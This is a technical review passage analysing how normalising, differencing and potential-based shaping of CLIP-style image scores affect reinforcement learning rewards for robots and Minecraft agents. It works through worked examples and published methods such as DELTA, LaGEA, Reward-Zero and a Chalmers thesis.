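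Reinforcement learning depends on comparing episodes, and rescaling scores within each episode removes much of the difference between good and bad episodes. It also magnifies noise. If the robot stands still and its score varies by 0.001, rescaling stretches that variation across the full range.

An agent can raise its return by making one frame worse. Suppose the robot stands, steps out of view for one frame and stands again, and the empty floor scores 0.150. The rescaled rewards are 1, 0 and 1, so the return is 2, which is more than the robot would get for kneeling in the first example.

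The agent also can't receive its rewards during the episode, because the highest and lowest scores are known only at the end. Calculating rewards from the scores so far would give the half-crouch a reward of 1 in the successful episode, because it is the best frame up to that point. Waiting until the end avoids this, but then the reward for a step depends on what the agent does later, while standard algorithms assume that it depends only on the current step. The half-crouch earns 0.34 in one episode and 0.43 in the other, and a critic given only the current state can't predict both.

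Rescaling is harmless when the aim is to compare the shapes of curves. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) rescales a learned reward and the true progress to the same range so that both fit on one graph. *SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also rescales its progress curves, but it anchors failed runs to successful ones, so a failure doesn't automatically reach 1. Neither paper trains an agent on the rescaled curves.

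### Standardising by mean and spread

Standardising scores with the mean and spread of a finished episode is worse than rescaling them, because it makes the rewards in every episode add up to 0. Without discounting, successful and failed episodes then have the same return.

Using only the scores so far avoids this, and it separates the two episodes in the table well. But the second reward is 1 if the score has risen and −1 if it has fallen, regardless of how much. The reward for staying at the goal also shrinks as kneeling becomes the robot's average pose. If the robot keeps kneeling after the first example episode, its reward falls to 0.14 by the hundredth step.

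The running mean and spread can instead cover all of training. At any given moment, this gives every episode the same shift and scale, so differences between episodes are preserved. But the shift changes as the agent improves. If the average score rises from 0.245 to 0.270, the reward for half-crouching changes from positive to negative. If the agent can end the episode, it may then earn more reward by stopping early than by staying alive.

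The simplest solution is to calculate the mean and spread once, before training. *Dream2Reward* (2026), a method for robot arms, uses fixed statistics for each task and applies them to every reward model it compares. This puts the models on similar scales and keeps each reward function constant while the agent learns. In the kneeling example, fixed bounds of 0.240 and 0.275 would give frame D a reward of 0.80 in every episode. That is still too high, but the successful episode would now have the higher return, 1.34 against 1.14.

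Another approach is to compare whole episodes with each other. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) gives each robot run i in a batch a single score Rᵢ and calculates

(Rᵢ − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation + a small constant)

Every step of the run then gets the same value, so no step gets more credit than another. A good run still gets a higher value than a bad one. If every run in the batch has the same score, all the values are 0 and the agent learns nothing from that batch.

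Fei and colleagues standardise only the failures. A successful run scores 1, and a failed run scores between 0 and 1 depending on how close it came to the successful runs, compared with the other failures. A failure can therefore never outscore a success, but the method needs to know which runs succeeded. Their robot policy's success rate rose from 48.9% to 99.2% on a standard set of simulated tasks. That gain is for the whole method, which uses a video model's embeddings instead of CLIP's, so it is unknown how much the standardising contributed.

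### Rewarding only a new best score

A new-best reward keeps the original scale but doesn't reward the agent twice for the same progress. A robot that stays half-crouched earns 0.012 once and then nothing. If it then kneels, it earns another 0.023. The agent also no longer misses out on future rewards when the episode ends at the goal.

Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, used a rule of this type for DECKARD, an agent that learns to collect and craft items in Minecraft. Its reward comes from MineCLIP, the version of CLIP trained on gameplay videos:

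r = 0.005 × max(0, average of the last 50 scores − 21)

The agent receives this reward only when the score reaches a new maximum for the episode. It also receives a reward of 1 for obtaining the item. The floor of 21 can't be a raw cosine, because cosines never exceed 1. If MineCLIP's scores are cosines divided by CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, the floor corresponds to a cosine of 0.21.

The averaging matters because a maximum is sensitive to noise. If a standing robot's score averages 0.240 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 100 independent frames will be about 0.290, higher than the average for kneeling. After a frame that scored this high by chance, real kneeling would earn no reward. Averaging 50 independent frames cuts the standard deviation of the result to 0.003.

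DECKARD's rule differs from the formula in the table because each new maximum earns the agent the score's full height above the floor, not just the increase. Suppose the kneeling robot's scores are multiplied by 100, and it jumps from standing (24.0) to kneeling (27.5). The 50-step average then rises on each of the next 50 steps. If the maximum is taken over this average, each of those steps earns a reward, for a total of 1.2, which is more than the reward for obtaining an item. Rewarding only the increases would give a total of 0.0175.

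Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, prove that rewarding only increases over the highest score so far gives a return equal to the highest score of the episode, if the first score counts as the first reward and there is no discounting. The agent therefore gets no extra return for reaching that score slowly.

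Their proof requires the agent to know its best score so far. Without it, the reward isn't well defined, because half-crouching earns 0.012 if the robot has only stood and 0 if it has already knelt. The best action can also depend on the best score so far. Suppose the robot can either lie down under the lamp, which always scores 0.268, or try to kneel, which scores 0.275 half the time and 0.240 otherwise. If its best score is 0.240, lying down earns 0.028 and trying to kneel earns 0.0175 on average. If its best score is 0.268, lying down earns nothing and trying to kneel earns 0.0035 on average. *To the Max* (2024) likewise adds the maximum so far to the state.

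This adds only one number per step, and it works in practice. Nägele and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft while keeping its highest speed low. Agents that had the maximum in their state balanced landing well and flying slowly better than agents penalised for speed at every step. DECKARD's policies for collecting items receive only the game's pixels, so they would have to infer the best score from the frames so far. With a 50-step average, knowing the best score isn't enough, because the next reward also depends on the recent scores.

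Nottingham and colleagues didn't test their reward rule against alternatives. DECKARD learned to make a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million steps, compared with 32 million for a version without a language model to plan the crafting, but both versions used the same reward. The rule also isn't standard for MineCLIP. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) includes MineCLIP as a competing method and uses MineCLIP's output for the goal directly as the reward.

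Some recent methods still reward only new progress, often measuring it along a reference example. The robot-arm system of Liu and colleagues gives its graded reward for following a generated video only when the robot's match goes beyond the progress already rewarded. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to language-model agents. A step in a failed attempt earns credit only if it resembles a later step of a successful attempt than any already credited. Repeating an action therefore earns nothing, even if noise makes its similarity slightly higher the second time.

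### A single score at the end

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does not normalise scores. It gives the agent a reward of 0 on every step except the last, when the reward is the similarity between a video of the whole episode and a description of the task, either a sentence or a demonstration video. Episodes last 128 steps, and the video encoder, S3D, receives 32 frames from each.

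Giving one unscaled score per episode preserves the difference between good and bad episodes, and the agent gains nothing extra by hovering. But the agent gets only one number for 128 actions and has to work out which of them mattered. Before any training on the true reward, agents trained with sentences such as "robot closing green drawer" earned more than twice as much of it on three robot-arm tasks as agents trained by two imitation methods.

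The method depends on the video encoder. When the researchers gave CLIP only the last frame of each episode, the reward was useless. They suggest it failed because CLIP lacks information about motion. That may not be the whole explanation, because a closed drawer should be visible in one frame, and the test changed the model and its training data as well as the number of frames.

Training also sometimes became unstable when agents moved from the unscaled *RoboCLIP* score to the true reward. Sontakke and colleagues suspect that the much smaller *RoboCLIP* rewards had left the critic's predictions on the wrong scale.

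In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) found that *RoboCLIP*'s scores can differ by up to three orders of magnitude within one task. For their comparisons, they rescaled the scores using the 5th and 95th percentiles for each task. Because these bounds are fixed, a moment in a bad episode can't get a high reward just for scoring better than the rest of that episode. Using percentiles also prevents a few extreme scores from compressing the others into a narrow range.

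They also tested how much scaling matters for *RoboReward*, a model that scores robot videos for progress. They trained agents on its scores with and without normalisation, and after converting them to success or failure. None of these led to consistent success. In another experiment, on fitting a nut, the reward from an untuned vision-language model kept rising during training although the robot never completed the task, a problem that rescaling would not have corrected.

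## Rewarding the change in score between frames

In Minecraft, Fan and colleagues had trouble with goals that stand still. An agent told to find a Nether portal, a gateway to another part of the game, has to walk up to the portal and go through it. When its reward at each step was the probability MineCLIP gave to the goal prompt, it could learn to stare at the portal without moving closer. They designed DELTA to prevent this by rewarding only the change in that probability, P:

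rₜ = Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁

Staring now earns nothing, because P stays the same.

DELTA was the agents' only reward on four tasks because the simulator can't check success on them: finding a Nether portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying carpets in a house. Success rates were 37%, 33%, 92% and 98%, and the first two varied by more than 40 percentage points between training runs. MineCLIP also classified episodes as successes or failures by comparing each episode's average reward with a cut-off, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with human labels on 200 sample episodes per task.

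Fan and colleagues report that DELTA suited this group of tasks better, but they published a comparison only for the animal tasks, where DELTA almost never succeeded. So it is unclear how much DELTA helped with the portal, though some algebra narrows down what it could have changed.

### The shaping theorem

The relevant theorem is about potential shaping, one of the changes to a reward that EPIC distance ignores. The agent already has a task reward R, such as 1 for kneeling, and each step from s to s′ adds the discounted change in the potential Φ:

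R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged, however badly someone chooses Φ. To see why, add up the extra rewards along a trajectory:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The same happens to every later potential, so after T steps the sum has telescoped to

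γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In an endless episode, the first term shrinks to zero. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose, so the returns of all policies shift by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

The theorem also has a converse, that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment unless more is known about that environment. In a 1998 example, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the same reward on every lap.

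If episodes can end, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the return and can favor the wrong behavior. Suppose kneeling gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode, Φ is the raw score, and γ = 0.99. The robot needs 200 steps to kneel, or it can fall over under the lamp in one step, which also ends the episode. Without the −Φ(s₀) term that both returns share, the return is 0.17 for kneeling and 0.27 for falling. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) explains that setting the potential of every terminal state to 0 fixes this. The return is then 0.14 for kneeling and 0 for falling.

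Their experiments show that this kind of shaping tolerates errors in the learned score. They asked small vision-language models which of two images was closer to the goal, trained a network on the answers, and used its output as a potential for robot-arm tasks with a true success reward. They also tried adding the same kind of learned score directly to the success reward. This helped on some tasks but interfered with learning on three others, including pressing a button. Using the score as a potential sped up learning on all the tasks, though only slightly on two where the model's answers were no better than chance.

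Another test replaced the model with artificial labels of known accuracy. Agents still learned to open a door when every label was wrong. Labels that were right 60% of the time were enough to speed up learning.

A raw CLIP score is therefore a safe potential if the agent also has a reliable success reward. The bright light can slow learning by leading the agent to the wrong place, but it can't make lying on the floor the best policy. However, many people use CLIP because they have no success reward, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the change in score can replace one.

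### When the change is the only reward

If the formula includes γ and the episode never ends, the change in score can't replace a task reward, because every policy has the same return, −Φ(s₀), and the agent has nothing to learn. At γ = 0.99, a robot that stands forever gets −0.0024 per step, for a discounted return of −0.24. A robot that half-crouches, then kneels and stays there gets 0.0095 and 0.0203 for its first two steps and −0.00275 for each step after that, which also gives a discounted return of −0.24.

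*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which uses potentials to train language-model agents, describes the small penalty for staying still as mildly discouraging steps that make no progress. But the penalty is (1 − γ)Φ, so it is larger for the kneeling robot than for the standing one. Over an endless episode, the total penalty exactly cancels the reward the robot received for kneeling.

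DELTA has no γ in its formula, although the agent's return is still discounted. Write G for the raw score's return, Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …. The scores that DELTA subtracts are Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) + …, which equals Φ(s₀) + γG. The return from DELTA is therefore

G − Φ(s₀) − γG = (1 − γ)G − Φ(s₀)

The return under DELTA is a fixed fraction of the raw return minus a constant, so the best policy is the same as for the raw score. Fan and colleagues used γ = 0.99, which makes the fraction 1%. If staring at the portal is the best way to collect P in an endless episode, it is also the best policy under DELTA.

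An episode that ends after T steps has one more term:

(1 − γ)G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The new term is what the agent would gain if the last frame's score continued forever. A raw reward needs this correction when an episode stops at the goal, and rewarding the change in score includes it automatically. A half-crouched robot gets 0 for hovering and 0.023 for kneeling, even if kneeling ends the episode. With raw scores, hovering was worth about 92 times as much as kneeling.

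DELTA also removes the need to find an almost exact constant to subtract. In the earlier example, the robot could either spend 20 more steps in a half-crouch before kneeling or fall over immediately, ending the episode at frame D. Under DELTA, falling earns 0.016 and kneeling earns 0.023 × 0.99²⁰ = 0.019, so kneeling is better. The margin is small, and if kneeling took 40 steps, falling would earn more.

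In a finite episode without discounting, the return is simply

Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

and only the last frame matters. The episode that goes from standing to half-crouching to kneeling (A, B, C) has a return of 0.035. The one in which the robot lies down under the lamp and then gets up into a half-crouch (A, D, B) has a return of 0.012, because the robot loses the reward for lying down when it gets up. Neither the raw score nor the new-best reward separates the two episodes as clearly.

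Most experiments fall between these cases. At γ = 0.99, the last frame has 37% of the weight in an episode of 100 steps but less than 1% in an episode of 500. Zhao and colleagues adjust this balance by keeping γ in the potential difference but adding up the rewards with a smaller discount factor, γρ, so intermediate potentials no longer cancel completely. Setting ρ = 1 restores full cancellation, and a smaller ρ gives more weight to the states the agent reaches next.

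### What DELTA can change in practice

In long episodes, DELTA barely changes the best policy, but it can still change how quickly the agent finds that policy and how stable the learning is.

Rewarding the change in score removes the large constant that makes raw returns hard for the critic to predict accurately enough. Under DELTA, a robot that stands forever has a return of 0. Subtracting a fixed number from the raw score does much the same, but someone has to choose that number for each prompt and scene.

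The constant may also explain the staring. Early in training, the critic's predictions of reward in front of the portal are still too low. Almost anything the agent does while looking at the portal is then followed by more reward than predicted, so the algorithm makes those actions, including standing still, more likely. With DELTA, standing still is followed by a reward of 0 and doesn't get this boost.

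The agents' imitation of stored episodes could matter more. For these four tasks, an episode qualified if its return was half a standard deviation above the stored average. Suppose two 500-step episodes both start with 50 steps at P = 0.2. In one, the agent then stares from a distance at P = 0.8. In the other, it walks for 400 steps at P = 0.6, while the portal moves in and out of view, and spends the last 50 steps right in front of it at P = 0.95. If returns are plain sums, staring has the higher return under the raw reward, 370 to 298, while walking has the higher return under DELTA, 0.75 to 0.60. The agent would therefore imitate different episodes under the two rewards, even though the best policy under discounting is nearly the same.

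These explanations are guesses, but they would be easy to test. Training an agent on P minus a constant, with and without imitation, would show how much of DELTA's advantage comes from centring the reward.

The failure with animals is easier to understand. P can fall because a cow runs out of view, which may have little to do with the agent's last action. Some goals also leave no lasting trace in the image. If P rises from 0.25 to 0.80 during a hunt and returns to 0.25 once the cow is gone, the changes add up to 0. The agents also had a bonus for success, but agents with only that bonus hunted or milked successfully in at most 0.3% of episodes. DELTA is better suited to goals that remain visible, such as a carpet on the floor.

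### Edits that break the cancellation

It is tempting to reward progress and ignore setbacks:

r = max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s))

A robot that moves back and forth between standing (A) and half-crouching (B) then earns 0.012 per cycle, because it is rewarded for going down and not penalized for coming back up. At γ = 0.99, repeating this forever gives a discounted return of 0.60, while kneeling and staying there gives 0.035. If each pose takes one step to reach, full squats from standing to kneeling and back give 0.88, so a reward meant to make the robot lower its body favors repeated squatting over staying down.

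Clipping also gives the agent reward for noise. If each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the clipped change for a robot that stands still averages 0.011 per step, almost as much as the real gain from half-crouching once. An agent could increase this reward by finding a view that flickers more.

The new-best reward largely avoids both problems. The hand-written rewards in the Minecraft experiments follow the same principle, and pay the agent for approaching an animal only when it gets closer than ever before. (For hunting cows, the record resets after each hit, so that the agent will chase the cow again.)

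The function tanh, which compresses any number into the range from −1 to 1, can safely be applied to the potential, since tanh(Φ) is just another potential. Applying it to the change in potential can stop the rewards from cancelling when the robot returns to its starting pose, because tanh shrinks one large change proportionally more than several small ones. Suppose the reward is tanh((Φ(s′) − Φ(s))/0.01). If the robot earns 0.83 + 0.98 by kneeling in two stages and loses 1.00 by standing up in one, it gains 0.82 per cycle after rounding. Dividing by 0.1 instead reduces the gain to 0.009, because tanh is almost a straight line for small inputs.

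### LaGEA

*LAGEA* (Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) uses several of these edits in a method for robot arms. A small vision-language model takes frames from each episode and generates a structured note about what went wrong. The method then rewards the agent for moving towards the goal and for moving in line with the note. Its image embeddings come from LIV, a relative of CLIP trained to track progress on tasks, and pass through further networks trained alongside the agent.

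With s, g and h for the processed embeddings of the current frame, the instruction and a picture of the goal, the goal part of the reward simplifies to

φ = ½[tanh(s·g / 2τ) + tanh(s·h / 2τ)]

r = tanh((γφ′ − φ) / τ)

where φ′ is the potential of the next frame and τ controls how soon tanh flattens out. The part based on the note uses the same kind of squashed difference and gives more weight to steps near key moments, such as first contact with an object. A weighted average of the two parts is multiplied by a factor ρ, which shrinks as the agent improves, and is then added to the task reward. The task reward is −1 or 1, and steps with a reward of 1 get no shaping.

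The paper describes this as potential-based shaping, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem allows the tanh inside φ, but the outer tanh, the weights for key moments, the changing ρ and the missing shaping on successful steps each prevent the shaping terms from cancelling exactly. By the paper's account, the combined shaping reward stays between −1 and 1 and ρ is always below 1, so the total reward for an unsuccessful step is still negative. Looping can therefore reduce the penalty for failing, but it can't make the total reward for failing positive.

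The average success rates were:

| Test | No image reward | FuRL | LaGEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, 10 tasks, fixed goals | 37.0% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Meta-World, 10 tasks, random goals | 49.8% | 64.6% | 70.4% |
| Fetch, 4 tasks | 34.2% | 44.2% | 51.7% |

FuRL, an earlier method, fine-tunes a score for the current frame and uses it directly as a reward. LaGEA did better than FuRL in all three tests, but more than half of its lead with random goals came from one task, pressing a button, where LaGEA reached 96% and FuRL 64%. The paper calls the Fetch result an absolute improvement of 17%, but the gain is 7.5 percentage points, which is 17% in relative terms.

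Chowdhury and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one by one, and each removal lowered performance. None of these tests replaced the changes in potential with the potentials themselves, so LaGEA's lead over FuRL could come from the notes, the choice of key moments or the shrinking weight. The format of the notes matters, since replacing the fixed format with free text lowered average success on six tasks from 99% to 79%.

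### Reward-Zero

Reward-Zero is closer to a plain CLIP reward, because Zhang and colleagues don't train the encoder. With s₀ for the embedding of the first frame, its potential is

Φ = 0.7(s·g) − 0.3(s·s₀)

and its reward is

r = base + β × sigmoid(k(Φ − τ)) × (1 + max(0, Φ − previous Φ))

The base is either Φ itself or its change since the previous step. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, is meant to add a bonus near completion, and the last factor increases that bonus when the agent makes progress.

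If the base reward is the change in score, its sum over an episode telescopes, but the sum of the bonuses does not. An agent near the goal collects the bonus on every step, so if success ends the episode, it can earn more by staying nearby than by reaching the goal. The clipped factor also rewards moving back and forth, but only slightly, since a rise of 0.02 in Φ increases the bonus by 2%.

With the published default settings (τ = 0.7, k = 10, β = 0.5), the bonus is almost always negligible for CLIP. A typical image-text similarity of 0.275 contributes only 0.19 to Φ, and the first-frame term usually lowers the total further. Even at Φ = 0.19, the sigmoid is only about 0.006. The threshold better suits another version of the method, which compares a written description of the scene with the goal text, because two texts can have a similarity close to 1.

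The first-frame penalty has a weakness of its own: it rewards any visible change. Suppose again that half-crouching moves the image embedding by 0.10, kneeling moves it by 0.25 and lying down under the lamp moves it by 0.40. The potentials are then:

| Frame | s·g | s·s₀ | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (standing, first frame) | 0.240 | 1.000 | −0.132 |
| B (half-crouched) | 0.252 | 0.995 | −0.122 |
| C (kneeling) | 0.275 | 0.969 | −0.098 |
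| D (lying, bright light) | 0.268 | 0.920 | −0.088 |

Lying under the lamp now scores highest, although the raw score put kneeling first.

The same penalty makes one of the paper's test results less impressive than it looks. In Zhang and colleagues' ranking test of 24 frames from six episodes, the potential was clearly higher at the end than at the start of every episode. But the first frame has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself, so any later frame that looks different is penalized less.

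The test was also small. The potential rose in 13 of 18 transitions (72%). Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so there is probably some signal. The best captioning systems got 12 right, a difference too small to mean anything. The potential rose at every stage in only two of the six episodes. Tasks with small objects, such as the peg, also gave weaker signals, and taking the difference between frames can't recover movement that the encoder doesn't detect.

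Zhang and colleagues added Reward-Zero to the simulator's hand-written reward during training. On a task where a four-legged robot walks to a target, agents learned faster and succeeded more often than with the hand-written reward alone, and the critic's errors fluctuated less. The signal can therefore help an agent that already has a good reward. The paper doesn't test whether changes in potential work better as the base than raw potentials.

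### A direct comparison on six tasks

Lundgren (2025) made the most direct comparison in a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Shaping Rewards with Temporal Information to Guide Reinforcement Learning*. Lundgren tested rewards based on the current frame, the change since the first frame, goal-baseline projection and the change over a recent interval, using six Meta-World tasks with objects in fixed positions. Each result is an average of four training runs.

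All the agents also received a reward for success. Because the time to the first success varied enormously, Lundgren gave each agent 50 successful episodes at the start. He measured the success rate over 150 training episodes, at a point between episode 200 and episode 1,000 depending on the task, so the results reflect how fast an agent learned more than its final skill.

The first comparison gave the image reward a weight of 0.05, the value recommended for FuRL:

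| Task | No image reward | Current frame (FuRL) | First frame subtracted | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 53.5% | 41.7% | 52.0% | 41.7% |
| Open door | 35.2% | 41.5% | 65.7% | 66.5% |
| Open window | 39.7% | 47.7% | 51.8% | 46.2% |
| Close window | 32.8% | 24.5% | 42.2% | 42.8% |
| Push puck | 28.0% | 35.0% | 26.7% | 28.2% |
| Press button | 56.2% | 76.8% | 77.7% | 68.8% |
| Average | 40.9% | 44.5% | 52.7% | 49.0% |

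Both subtracting the first frame and projecting seem to help, mostly because of gains on the door task. The advantage depends on the baseline prompt, though. These results used "robot arm beside table". With prompts that describe the unsolved task, such as "closed door", the averages fell to 45.1% for subtraction and 41.9% for projection.

Raising the weight from 0.05 to 1 mattered more than either formula, increasing the average for the current-frame reward from 44.5% to 63.8%. Lundgren didn't test the other two formulas at the higher weight, so their lead may only be due to a poor choice of weight for FuRL.

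The rewards for recent change have the form

r = cos(f(s, s − s₋ₖ), h(g − b))

where s₋ₖ is the embedding from k steps earlier, and f and h are small trained networks. A simpler version leaves the current frame out of f and uses only the change. Lundgren compared these with the current-frame reward at its better weight:

| Task | Current frame | Change only | Change and position | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
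| Open drawer | 56.2% | 30.0% | 77.7% | 91.8% |
| Open door | 83.0% | 90.3% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Open window | 54.8% | 68.5% | 81.2% | 74.5% |
| Close window | 42.7% | 59.3% | 76.5% | 78.5% |
| Push puck | 56.5% | 39.2% | 51.3% | 54.2% |
| Press button | 89.3% | 80.2% | 85.7% | 84.7% |
| Average | 63.8% | 61.2% | 78.1% | 80.0% |

"Change and position" means that the network receives both the change and the current frame, and "both rewards" adds the current-frame reward. The change-only agents also had a current-frame reward, but with a weight of only 0.05. The change alone did no better on average than the current frame. With the current frame as context, it did much better on four tasks and slightly worse on two. This makes sense for a robot arm, since moving left may be correct before it grasps the handle and wrong afterwards.

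These results are less encouraging for frozen CLIP than they look, because the encoder was LIV and the two networks learned from the agent's own episodes. Training raised the reward for changes that occurred in successful episodes and lowered it for the reverse changes. After training, the reward was almost always at its maximum or minimum. With objects in fixed positions, much of the benefit could come from recognising the movements of earlier successes. The sentence may contribute very little, because each task has only one goal and the trained networks can adapt to almost any fixed text embedding. The choice of baseline prompt made no consistent difference to these rewards.

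They also showed no sign of helping an agent find its first success. In separate runs without the 50 successful episodes, the first success took 464 episodes on average with the change-and-position reward added to FuRL and 349 with FuRL alone. The runs varied so much that this difference may be due to chance.

The thesis also doesn't test DELTA. Its reward measures the direction of the change and ignores its size, so it doesn't telescope. If half-crouching and kneeling each give a reward of 1 and jumping back up gives −1, the robot gains 1 per cycle. The success reward and the training on real successes probably kept agents out of such loops, but a frozen encoder used alone would have neither.

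### Noise in differences

Subtracting one noisy score from another can make the noise worse. If both scores have noise with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between the two errors is c, the noise in the difference has standard deviation

σ√(2(1 − c))

If the noise in each frame's score is independent with a standard deviation of 0.02, the noise in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.028, more than twice the step of 0.012 from standing to half-crouching. If the noise in the two frames has a correlation of 0.9, this falls to 0.009. The difference is less noisy than a single score whenever the correlation is above 0.5. Taking the difference cancels the effect of a lamp that stays on, but it amplifies flicker, and if the robot walks under the lamp, the difference includes the full effect of the jump in brightness.

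Real control steps are often much smaller than those in the example. Suppose kneeling takes 35 steps, each raising the score by 0.001. If each frame's score has independent noise of 0.02, it takes about 3,200 pairs of neighbouring frames for the average change to be two standard errors above zero. With frames 20 steps apart, the change is 0.020 and 8 pairs are enough.

Noise also affects the return of a whole episode. In an undiscounted episode of 100 steps, the raw returns of a robot that kneels almost throughout and one that stands differ by about 3.5, and the noise in each return has a standard deviation of 0.2. With DELTA, the returns differ by 0.035 and the noise is 0.028, because the return depends only on the first and last frames. The raw return averages out the noise of 100 frames, while DELTA's does not. In a long discounted episode, DELTA's disadvantage is smaller because its return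 is mostly a scaled copy of the raw one.

Longer gaps help here as well. If the agent receives Φₜ − Φₜ₋ₖ at every step, the undiscounted sum is the total of the last k scores minus the total of the first k. With k = 20, the difference between the two robots is 0.70 and the noise is 0.13. This is the same reward, apart from scale, as the change in a moving average of the last k scores:

averageₜ − averageₜ₋₁ = (Φₜ − Φₜ₋ₖ) / k

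MineCLIP already does some of this smoothing because it scores 16 frames at a time. Fan and colleagues also penalised abrupt changes in the agent's choice of actions, since jerky camera movements made the scores unreliable.

A longer gap delays the reward and makes it harder to tell which of the k actions caused it. The reward also depends on older frames, so a critic given only the current frame can't predict it properly. Slow changes in lighting cancel less well too. Zhang and colleagues found that computing Reward-Zero every 25 steps worked slightly better than every 50, but that comparison also changed how often the agent received a reward.

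A few recorded episodes are enough to choose a starting value for k. An experimenter can calculate Φₜ − Φₜ₋ₖ for several values of k, both on successful episodes and on episodes where the robot stands still, and pick the smallest k at which the typical increase in the successful episodes exceeds the noise in the still ones. If no k meets this condition, the score probably contains too little information about progress for a reward based on differences to work.
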